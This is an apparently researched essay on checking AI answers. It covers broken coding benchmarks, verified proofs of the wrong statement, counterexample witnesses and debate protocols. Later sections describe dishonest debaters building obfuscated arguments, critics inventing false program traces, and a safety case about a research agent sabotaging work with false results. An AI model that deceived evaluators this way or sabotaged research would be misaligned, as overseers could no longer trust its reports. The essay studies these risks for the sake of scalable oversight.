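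Tests written by professionals also reject good work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for 500 problems that users and developers reported in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests decide whether each fix works. People screened the set before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, and 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. The 138 are not typical of the set, but the 82 faulty problems among them make up at least 16% of the whole. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

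OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes one person's audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some tests required the exact class names from the original fix, which a model could know only by guessing or by having memorised them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the problem to the tasks coming from real software projects. A test that a maintainer wrote for one fix can easily reject another that works equally well.

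### Whether the check really ran

A critic may describe a failing run that never happened. An evaluator who executes the program will discover this, but one who only reads the critique has to trace the program by hand or trust the critic.

The judges in the main experiment by Elasky and colleagues were in that position. They read programs and puzzle solutions without running anything. The experiment compared debate, in which a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, to a baseline in which the answering model argues for its own work unopposed. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

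| Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B (programs) | +1.4 points | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B (programs) | −0.2 points | 61–67% | 25–53% |

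The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. Only one model, Claude Opus, rated how much the judges checked, and nobody has compared its ratings with a person's, so the contrast between rows is more reliable than the exact percentages.

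In one successful case, a program had to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes add up to a requested total, or report that no such tree exists. The program accepted any total of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge derived it again and wrote its own test with three points. The smallest total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program reported reaching a lower one.

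A case from gpt-oss-20B went badly. The program under review was

```
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

For n = 0 the right output is 1. The loop never runs, because 1 is not less than 0, so `m` stays at 1 and the program prints 4. The critic correctly said that the program fails at n = 0, but misreported the output as 0. The judge made a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for n = 0 because of a special rule, which the program doesn't contain. Based on this table, the judge called the critic wrong and the program correct, with a stated confidence of 0.99. Neither model had run the program, which is three lines long.

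Critics also invent failures. In another exchange, a critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a step that lowers a running count at the end of each round, and reported the program's output as −1 when it was 3. When the answering model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics objected to correct answers in 3.0–10.7% of all cases in the programming tasks, compared with 0.8–1.7% in the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a made-up trace of a program looks plausible to a judge who doesn't run it, while a made-up puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples.

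An evaluator who can run the program must still understand whether the test works. One BigCodeBench test file left out a value that every solution needs, so every program crashed at the first test, whatever its quality. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says a check can fail in two ways. It may not run reliably on the intended work, or it may run but be unable to tell good work from bad. She recommends that each verdict name the versions of the work and the checker, and the environment in which the check ran.

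### Verified proofs of the wrong statement

An evaluator can use a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle to check a formal proof without reading it, but still needs to know that the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, wrote a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. Checking x = 0 is enough to refute the factorisation, because the expression is 1 there but the product is −1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof, and it returned a valid proof that corrected the factorisation. Lean's approval was therefore evidence for the theorem but gave no information about the argument they had submitted.

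Bastounis and colleagues also examined the Lean code that OpenAI published with its announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that the code is not evidence for the written proof, which needs ordinary peer review.

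*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes a plainer mismatch. Claude Opus formalised an AI-written proof that an algorithm's output is complete and minimal, and Isabelle accepted the formal version. A human reviewer then noticed that the theorems covered only an abstract model of the algorithm and were not connected to the algorithm's actual output. In a later run, Claude changed the completeness statement to match the paper.

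Experts also make mistakes when they formalise theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people formalised by hand and then reviewed. AI audits later found errors in 11 of the formal statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project in statistical learning theory, reports three wrong formal statements that the AI system trying to prove them missed in several rounds of checking. A person found them by constructing counterexamples. The project recommends that people review every statement before the proving starts, and reread any that the system repeatedly fails to prove.

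Comparing the formal statement with the English one requires a systematic method, but less knowledge than reading the proof. A prompt in *AIProver* (2026) has the model go through the English sentence clause by clause and name the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. The model then looks for anything in the formal statement that the English does not require. *Beyond the Library* (2026) deletes AI-written comments from the formal code so that they can't bias the second model, which compares the statements. This fits what Kaufman and colleagues found about comments that leave something out.

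### Whether the failure matters

Suppose an AI system claims that a maze has a way out and draws a path to show it. A critic points to a place where the path goes through a wall. Anyone can check this, and it shows that the path is invalid. But as Fok and Weld note, an invalid path does not prove that the maze has no way out, though a valid one would prove that it has. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether it is judging the path or the claim that the maze has a way out.

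As with the binary search witness, a failing input shows a flaw only if the program was supposed to handle it. The failure at n = 0 is a flaw because the problem allows 0 as an input. A fix that fails a test only because it names a class differently is as good as the original, unless another program looks for the class by its original name.

How much a flaw matters also depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the answer. The extra derivative in OpenAI's Lean code seems harmless to the main theorem, since the formal proof still reaches that theorem. But a mathematician who wanted to use the lemma in other work could not rely on the Lean code for the stronger version in the paper.

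This may be the hardest of the four questions when the flaw is deep. In seven of the 50 *Annals* papers, the audit found that the theorem was false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial ones that a specialist reader supplies without noticing. A critic could give a valid counterexample to each theorem, and an evaluator from outside the field could confirm every one without being able to tell a slip in the wording from a mistake that ruins the result.

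## Which deep flaws can be turned into checkable evidence?

Whether a critic can turn a deep flaw into checkable evidence depends mainly on the logical form of the flawed claim. One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, even if the counterexample was hard to find or the reason behind it is hard to explain. Other kinds of claims take more evidence to refute, and some can't be refuted by any finite amount of evidence.

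| Claim in the answer | Smallest witness against it | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Every case has this property" | One case that lacks it | The case meets the claim's conditions and lacks the property |
| "This never happens" | One finite run in which it happens | The run is possible and the event occurs in it |
| "Outsiders can't learn the secret" | Two runs that differ only in the secret but look different from outside | The public inputs match and the public outputs differ |
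| "This eventually happens" | In a finite system, a run that returns to an earlier state before the event | The two states are identical |
| "This fails at most once in 1,000 runs" | A sample with too many failures | The sample is fair and the failures are real |
| "One limit covers every case" | A recipe that beats any proposed limit | The recipe always works |
| "This step of the proof is valid" | One case in which the step fails | The case meets the step's assumptions |

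### Claims about a single run

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, sorted claims about what a program does over time into two kinds. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that stops simply repeats its final state, and a property P as a set of runs. P is a *safety* property if every run that breaks it does so by some identifiable point:

if a run σ is not in P, then for some i, no run that begins with the first i states of σ is in P.

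Those i states are the witness. For example, a railway's signalling program may be required to ensure that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track at once. If a recording shows two trains there together, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

P is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning of a run can continue into a run in P. One example is the claim that every request eventually gets a reply. An evaluator who has watched an unanswered request for a week has not refuted this claim, because the reply could still come on the eighth day.

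A critic can avoid this problem if the system has a finite number of states and each state determines the next. If such a system returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. Suppose a binary search sets `lo = mid` where it should set `lo = mid + 1`, and it is searching for 3 in the list [1, 3]. It starts with `lo` at 0 and `hi` at 1, so the midpoint rounds down to 0. The element there is too small, so the program sets `lo` to 0. Both `lo` and `hi` now have their starting values, so the search never ends. The evaluator can confirm this by comparing their values before and after the step.

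The comparison has to cover everything that influences the next step, since a program that also reads a clock may eventually leave the loop. If several processes run at once, a repeated state shows only that the system can loop forever when the processes take turns in a particular order, and the specification may exclude that order as unfair. Specifications often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "Every request gets a reply within five seconds" is a safety property, and a request that goes six seconds without a reply refutes it.

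Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the claim that a program sorts any list combines "it never stops with an unsorted list" (safety) and "it always stops" (liveness). A critic can refute the safety claim with one list and the wrong output it produces, but refuting the liveness claim requires a repeated state or an argument that the program never stops.

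### Claims that compare runs

A login page is supposed to hide who has an account. A visitor types Ann's address with a made-up password, and the page shows "wrong password". On an otherwise identical copy of the system where Ann has no account, the same input produces "unknown user". Neither message is a fault by itself, but together they prove a leak, because the visitor did the same thing both times and saw different results.

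*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extends the theory of safety and liveness to claims about a system's runs taken together. One secrecy policy in the paper requires that any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start also look alike afterwards. A pair of finite runs is enough to refute it.

Some leaks take more than two runs to expose. A system might split a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and promise never to release all k. If it releases a different share in each run, the witness consists of k runs. Clarkson and Schneider also reduce such a problem to a claim about a single run by treating k copies of the system, running side by side, as one larger system. For the login page, two copies giving different answers then becomes an event in one finite run, which ordinary testing tools can search for.

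Other secrecy policies allow a system to behave randomly. One of them requires that for any two runs there is a third, with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. To prove that a system violates this policy, a critic must show that for some pair of runs the third is impossible. No collection of observed runs can do that, since the missing run might still occur later.

Averages raise a similar difficulty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a promise that the mean response time over all runs is at most one second. Slow runs can make this promise hard to believe, but no finite observation can strictly refute it, because enough fast runs afterwards would bring the mean down.

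Suppose an answer says that a program fails at most once in 1,000 runs, and a critic presents three failures in 500. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the runs were independent, the probability of three or more failures would be

1 − Σ C(500, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(500−k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2,

which is 1 − (0.6064 + 0.3035 + 0.0758), or about 1.4%. Anyone can repeat this in a spreadsheet. It is harder to know how the critic came by its 500 runs. A critic that ran twenty batches of 500 and reported only the worst would have a chance of about 25% of presenting at least three failures, even if the claimed rate were true. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and drawing the inputs itself. The 1.4% is also not the probability that the claim is true, which depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

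### Claims that one limit covers every case

*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) collects counterexamples that the mathematician Suvrit Sra found mostly with OpenAI's GPT models. One is to a conjecture from a 2016 problem list about any n symmetric tables of numbers, each with n rows and none larger than 1 by a standard measure of size. According to the conjecture, someone can always choose whether to add or subtract each table so that the total stays below C times a figure for the tables' combined spread, where C is the same for every n.

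No single example can refute this, because a defender can always reply with a larger C. The counterexample is a recipe for n = 2^m tables. Even with the best choice of signs, the total divided by the spread is

(m − 1) / √(m + 1),

which grows without limit as m grows. To beat C = 2, the recipe needs 128 tables. To beat C = 10, it needs 2^103, far more than anyone could write down. The evaluator therefore can't confirm the refutation by running examples and has to follow the proof that the formula is right, which takes about half a page, or have a proof assistant check it.

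### A bad step in the proof of a true theorem

When a faulty proof has a true conclusion, the theorem has no counterexample, but the faulty step may have one, like the drawing that refuted the rectangle proof. Imre Lakatos worked out this distinction in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a philosophical dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils argue about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

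To prove the formula, the teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. With one face gone, the sum should now be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time, asserting that each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the sum never changes. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, which completes the proof.

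A pupil objects by removing a triangle from the middle. The cube's flat network has 8 corners, 17 edges and 10 triangles, so the sum is 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. Taking out one of the two triangles that make up the central square removes only a face, because the neighbouring triangles still use all its edges and corners. The sum drops to 0, so the teacher's assertion is false, though the formula still holds for the cube.

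Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof, whereas a *global* counterexample refutes the theorem. The teacher can repair the proof by removing triangles from the outside, in a suitable order. The pupil's triangle is enough to show that the proof fails as written, and an evaluator can check it just by counting. It doesn't show how hard the repair will be.

The pupils also propose a global counterexample, a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil replies that this isn't a polyhedron, a move Lakatos calls *monster-barring*. The dispute is about what "polyhedron" means in the theorem, so an evaluator who accepts the arithmetic still has to decide whether the hollow cube counts as one.

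If the faulty step is true but unproved, not even a local counterexample exists, so a critic can only point to the gap. The evaluator then has to judge whether the missing argument is routine or the main difficulty of the proof.

### How a critic produces a witness

Most witnesses come from some kind of search. The simplest is random testing, in which a person states a property that a program should have and a tool such as QuickCheck tries random inputs until one violates the property. Random testing is bad at finding rare conditions and would have missed the overflow in Java's binary search. *SMT solvers* handle such cases by looking for values that satisfy a list of constraints. A solver asked for two positions, each between 0 and 2,147,483,647, whose 32-bit sum is negative would return a pair almost at once. A tool called KLEE runs a program on symbols in place of actual inputs and uses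 a solver to work out which inputs lead down each path.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out the limits of these tools. A solver needs a formal description of the system, which most claims lack. In many problems, the inputs that cause a failure are also too rare for a blind search to find.

One case in Sra's collection shows a critique changing from an argument into a witness. In 2017 Thomas Courtade asked whether a certain inequality holds for the volumes of convex bodies, which are solids without dents or holes. In 2022 Sra showed by hand that it fails, with a three-step argument that reduces the question to a known fact about surface area. The argument proves that counterexamples exist without producing one, and following it takes training in geometry. In August 2026 a random search over shapes with whole-number coordinates turned up dozens of explicit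 counterexamples in four dimensions. For the one Sra presents, the inequality would require that

28 × 108 ≤ 68 × 44,

or 3,024 ≤ 2,992. Each of the four numbers is a volume that a computer can work out by adding at most 126 whole numbers. Nobody can picture these shapes, but an evaluator who knows the volume formula can check the refutation with a short program.

A false conjecture may have no counterexamples in small cases. In 2017 Sra conjectured that a certain alternating sum of matrices is always positive, after testing it numerically with four matrices. The collection includes a counterexample with six matrices and a proof that the conjecture holds for up to five, so more tests with four could not have refuted it.

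Once a critic has a witness, it can often shrink it by deleting parts while the failure persists. The binary search with the endless loop also fails when it looks for 11 in [1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11], but it takes several rounds to reach the loop. Deleting elements leads to a list of two, where the first round already returns to the starting state. The search works with one element, so two is the minimum. A minimal case is easier to check and can also help explain the failure, since every part of it is necessary. Some witnesses can't shrink much. For example, a search of the whole array triggers the overflow bug only if the array has at least 2^30 + 1 elements.

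Rounding can produce false counterexamples. Most programming languages store 0.1 and 0.2 as approximations and give their sum as 0.30000000000000004, so a critic could wrongly reject the claim that the sum is 0.3. Exact arithmetic on fractions avoids this. Where the numbers have no exact form, a program can use *interval arithmetic*, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and rounds them outwards at each step. Sra's collection has a counterexample that needs this, a matrix with 21 rows for which a ratio claimed never to exceed 1 is about 1.0000006. The computed bounds on the ratio agree to more than 30 decimal places. Without them, an evaluator might reasonably attribute such a small excess to rounding.

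If an answer reports an experiment and the data and code are available, the evaluator can rerun the analysis without understanding the method. A different result is evidence against the report, but only if the evaluator used the same data, software versions and random seed. Otherwise the results may differ for harmless reasons. Repeating the experiment with new participants gives only another sample, which is as hard to interpret as a failure rate. Sometimes the evaluator can find an error from the reported numbers alone. If 20 people each gave a whole-number rating, the ratings must add up to a whole number, so their average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47, which would require a total of 69.4.

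A critic may also be able to tell two things apart without being able to explain the difference to the evaluator. Suppose a critic disputes an answer that two large networks are identical except for the names of their points. The evaluator secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, copies it with new random names, and asks the critic which one it copied. If the answer is right, the copy could equally well have come from either network, so the critic can only guess, and the probability of 20 correct guesses in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

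This blind test is what computer scientists call an *interactive proof*. It can work where ordinary witnesses may not, because no type of short certificate is known to exist for every pair of different networks. The evaluator must keep the coin toss secret and make sure the new names remove every other clue. If the copy lists its points in the original order, for example, a critic could pass without knowing of any real difference.

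### How well AI critics find witnesses

Early results were poor. In February 2025 Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a set of 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Given the problem and an incorrect program, a model had to write a short program that printed an input on which the submission failed. A script checked that the input obeyed the problem's limits. A valid input counted as a counterexample if the submission and a known correct program gave different outputs on it.

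OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs in the standard set-ups. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate at finding counterexamples only from 8.6% to 9.3%. They concluded that finding the fault in a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

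The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. They discarded programs that a minute of random inputs could break, and gave priority to those that had passed all the organisers' tests and failed only when someone found a counterexample after the contest. The 48% figure for solved problems is also an estimate from ratings, not a direct count. Still, if a critic that finds 9% of flaws reports nothing, the formula for an unsuccessful search lowers a 50% probability of a flaw only to about 48%.

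REFUTE also showed how critics produce invalid counterexamples. In one set-up, the models wrote a simple, slow program for the problem and tried random inputs to find one where its output differed from the submission's. On average, 35% of cases ended with an invalid counterexample. In 86% of those, the slow program was wrong, so the critic had the wrong expected output. When DeepSeek-V3 could compare against a correct program, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

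*Fuzzing* tools largely avoid the problem of expected results. They feed a program many random or malformed inputs and watch for crashes, failed internal checks and memory leaks. Each failure comes with the input that caused it, so a bug report can include that input and the program version. An AI system that suspects a fault from reading the code can do the same, running an input first and reporting the fault only if the program fails. The maintainer can then rerun the input before reading any argument, and set the report aside if the program doesn't fail. This saves time because a plausible but mistaken argument takes about as long to read as a correct one.

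The models in REFUTE are now old, and the record in mathematics from 2026 is much stronger. Sra lists ten conjectures that people claim AI systems disproved that year, including the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. His own collection, begun in August 2026, contains 18 refuted statements in 14 cases. For 16 of them the check comes down to exact arithmetic on fractions, and for the other two it uses interval bounds. Sra proposes three criteria for admitting a counterexample:

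1. The refuted statement appeared in public before anyone looked for the counterexample.
2. The counterexample respects all the original conditions.
3. Others can verify it independently, for instance by exact arithmetic or with a proof assistant.

The first criterion excludes statements someone invented in order to refute them. The second addresses a common way counterexamples fail. Sra mentions a claimed AI disproof of another well-known conjecture, the Connes rigidity conjecture. The disproof is reportedly invalid because the AI system used an object that the conjecture excludes.

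One entry refutes a theorem that McSwiggen and Sahi had stated in a 2026 preprint about a family of polynomials with two parameters. With two variables and equal parameters, two members of the family are

A(x, y) = x² + xy + y² and B(x, y) = xy.

We divide each by its value at the reference point (r, 1), where r is the common value of the parameters and lies between 0 and 1. The theorem implies that at (1, 1) the result for A is at least as large as the result for B. When r = 1/2, the result for A is 3 / (7/4) = 12/7, and the result for B is 1 / (1/2) = 2. Since 12/7 is less than 2, the theorem is false.

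The arithmetic is at school level, but connecting it to the theorem requires more advanced knowledge. The evaluator has to accept that the polynomials take this form when the parameters are equal, that the theorem covers the point (1, 1), and that the theorem ranks A above B. A specialist can confirm these facts quickly, but anyone else has to look up definitions or take the facts on trust.

The two fractions also don't show where the proof went wrong. Sra shows separately, in an appendix, that the proof drops a factor that comes from dividing by the value at the reference point. In this example the factor is 1/r, and without it the result for B would be 1 and the inequality would seem to hold. Dividing by the values at (1, 1) instead makes the inequality true in the two-variable case. The witness was enough to refute the theorem, but the corrected version came from understanding the error.

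The collection is good evidence that AI systems can find such witnesses, but it is poor evidence of how often they succeed because it doesn't count failed searches. It also includes human work. Sra had refuted Courtade's inequality by hand, and some entries in the appendix don't meet his criteria. He audited most of the entries, and an AI system audited a few. Who audited them matters less than it would for a collection of proofs, because readers can rerun the published checks.

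*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof and another copy criticizes it. The writer can also send questions to a compute worker, a separate AI agent with mathematical software. In FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems, expert referees judged six of the system's solutions correct up to minor revisions.

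The compute worker produced the system's witnesses. In several cases it found counterexamples to intermediate claims in a draft, or found that they failed in some other way. Schmitt and colleagues think it helped most when a draft contained concrete claims it could check independently, and less when the proof needed a new strategy. They don't say how many counterexamples it found.

The critic's verdicts did not always match the referees'. On one problem, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted intermediate versions seven times, while critics that started afresh rejected all of them. The referees agreed that the solution was incomplete. On another problem, the critic rejected every version, although the referees found the final one correct up to minor revisions. The critic's objections may have been partly right, since a solution that needs minor revisions can still have real faults.

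On a third problem, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not prove. Schmitt and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review the proof again. It identified the critical part as the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it changed its verdict to major revisions. It agreed with high confidence that the assertion was unproved only after reading the referees' reports. The referees did not need to show that the assertion was false to reject the proof. A rule that accepts only objections with a counterexample would have protected the sound proof from unfounded objections, but it would also have missed this flaw unless the assertion was false.

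## Which deep flaws resist being turned into checkable evidence?

The referees who rejected that FirstProof solution could at least name the assertion that lacked a proof. A critic is worse off when it can detect that an argument contains a false step but can't tell which one.

Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A remainder test like the one for 91 shows within a second that the number is composite. An AI system nevertheless answers that it is prime. Its argument divides the possible divisors, from 2 up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and states that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten statements is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. A critic that could always identify the range containing that prime could split that range into ten, choose again, and find the prime after about 300 rounds.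 Nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number, so the critic can say that one of the ten statements is wrong but not which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument supports a false answer and has a flaw that both sides know exists but neither can find in a reasonable time.

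### How debate reduces a dispute to one step

The problem matters most for *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, an evaluator picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. In the recursive version, the defender of the answer splits it into smaller claims, and the critic chooses one to attack. The defender then splits that claim, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for the evaluator to judge.

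In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the answer is a large change to a program. The critic says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The critic attacks one step, a call to a library function. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The evaluator can settle this by looking up the version, without reading the program.

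Debate is very efficient when the critic knows where to look for the error. If the answer comes from a million-step computation, the critic can rerun it and compare its result at the halfway point with the defender's. If the two differ, the first error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Twenty halvings narrow the search to a single step. The ten ranges don't allow this kind of comparison.

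The defender could instead write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation was short. Debate therefore has to explore a small part of the argument. It works only if making false claims is reliably harder than refuting them, which *FindTheFlaws* (2025) states as a hypothesis. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that debate will fail if an honest debater can't efficiently counter bad-faith arguments.

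### Obfuscated arguments between people

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described the problem in December 2020, after they had run debates between people about physics questions. They credit Irving and others with recognizing years earlier that the best play in a debate can be too hard to compute. They added that dishonest debaters could often use ordinary language to build arguments that create this difficulty. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

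Their recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true as far as anyone present knows. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because its condition is not met. Finding the false claim therefore requires working out whether A is true. With a slightly more elaborate pair of claims, the debater can split each claim again so that a true one gets two true parts and a false one gets exactly one false part. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so an evaluator who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

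Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate. The critic could probably persuade the evaluator that the proof behind the remainder test is much easier to check than a search for factors, so finding no error in the proof is stronger evidence. The physics arguments gave the evaluator no such clue. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could invalidate them too. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison, less than half of each argument tree contained about 30 claims. The evaluator often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the smallest claims, which they call probably unreasonable. A dishonest critic can also say that an honest argument has an error somewhere, and the evaluator then hears the same exchange as when an honest critic attacks a flawed argument.

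They blame a mismatch between how experts know things and how they can justify that knowledge to a layperson. An expert may be right to be 90% confident because of concepts and instincts built up over many cases. An argument that avoids those concepts is long and unfamiliar, and the expert may be bad at finding errors in it. They conclude that an evaluator can trust arguments small enough to search completely and arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

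### An estimator in place of a critic

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, which no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The defender, Alice, still splits her claim into parts, but the critic, Bob, only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice picks one part, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part again. She earns points if Bob's estimates for the new parts imply a probability that differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the evaluator judges the small claim that is left, and that verdict replaces Bob's next estimate.

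When Alice claims that a composite number is prime, Bob can say that one of her ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain one.

| Round | Bob's estimate for the claim under debate | Bob's estimate for each of its ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 99.9999% |

These estimates are consistent with one another. In round 2, the chosen range has a 10% chance of containing the factor, so each of its ten parts has a 1% chance. Suppose Alice says at the end that 99.9999% is too low. She gains a millionth of a point if the last claim is true, and loses almost a whole point in the one case in a million where it is false. On average she gains nothing, unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob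 with more computing power than she has, but not vastly more, who limits her average gains in this way.

The protocol also has to reward Alice when she is right, and this takes stronger assumptions. Suppose the number really is prime and Alice offers the same ten ranges honestly. Bob can give the same estimates, and her reward at the end is a millionth of a point, which is too small to train on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be *stable*. If ε is the largest probability that any one part is wrong, an argument is stable with parameter ρ when

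P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

If a claim has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10. Suppose instead the claim is that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study reverses the claim, and ρ is 50. An unstable argument can still be correct, but the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. Alice can still win if she finds one stable argument.

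She must also be able to answer every part correctly, including parts that the debate never reaches. Each claim must split into few parts, because the bound on Bob's effort contains the factor q × 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 128 for two parts and about 10.7 billion for ten. This bound is an upper limit, and a real estimator might need much less effort. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the present authors found and repaired.

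*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a direct objection. Bob wins at once if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise he picks a part to debate. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a statistical assumption, when in truth no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so checking one at random exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, Bob would have to check all 50, but he can win by objecting that her claim is too sensitive.

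With ρ = 4 in each of five rounds, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability. If every claim split into 99 parts, the full tree would have 99^5 final claims, about 9.5 billion. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one gives its guarantee for each question separately, and neither side can do better than being honest, whatever the other does.

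Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol uses the evaluator only for yes-or-no verdicts, the number of verdicts it needs must grow as fast as ρ^d for d rounds. Better rules can't avoid this growth for fragile arguments. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile because one false step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. Both papers are theoretical, and training actual debaters this way is a separate task.

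### The place of the problem in a safety case

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate. The case then rests on four claims:

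1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers.
3. The agent does not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Obfuscated arguments could undermine the claim that debate rewards correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and has people judge each branch. This would expose an obfuscated argument, because one branch ends in the false step, but it would take far too much work to run. A real debate follows only one branch and can miss that step. Buhl and colleagues call this the primary way debate can depart from the ideal procedure, and they ask for a proof that the chosen protocol prevents it.

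They had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. They left the evidence for stability blank because they weren't sure how to support it. Where stability fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but useless. They also note that a debater could define a term differently in different branches, which prover-estimator debate would not catch. They judge that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

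### Flaws with no false step

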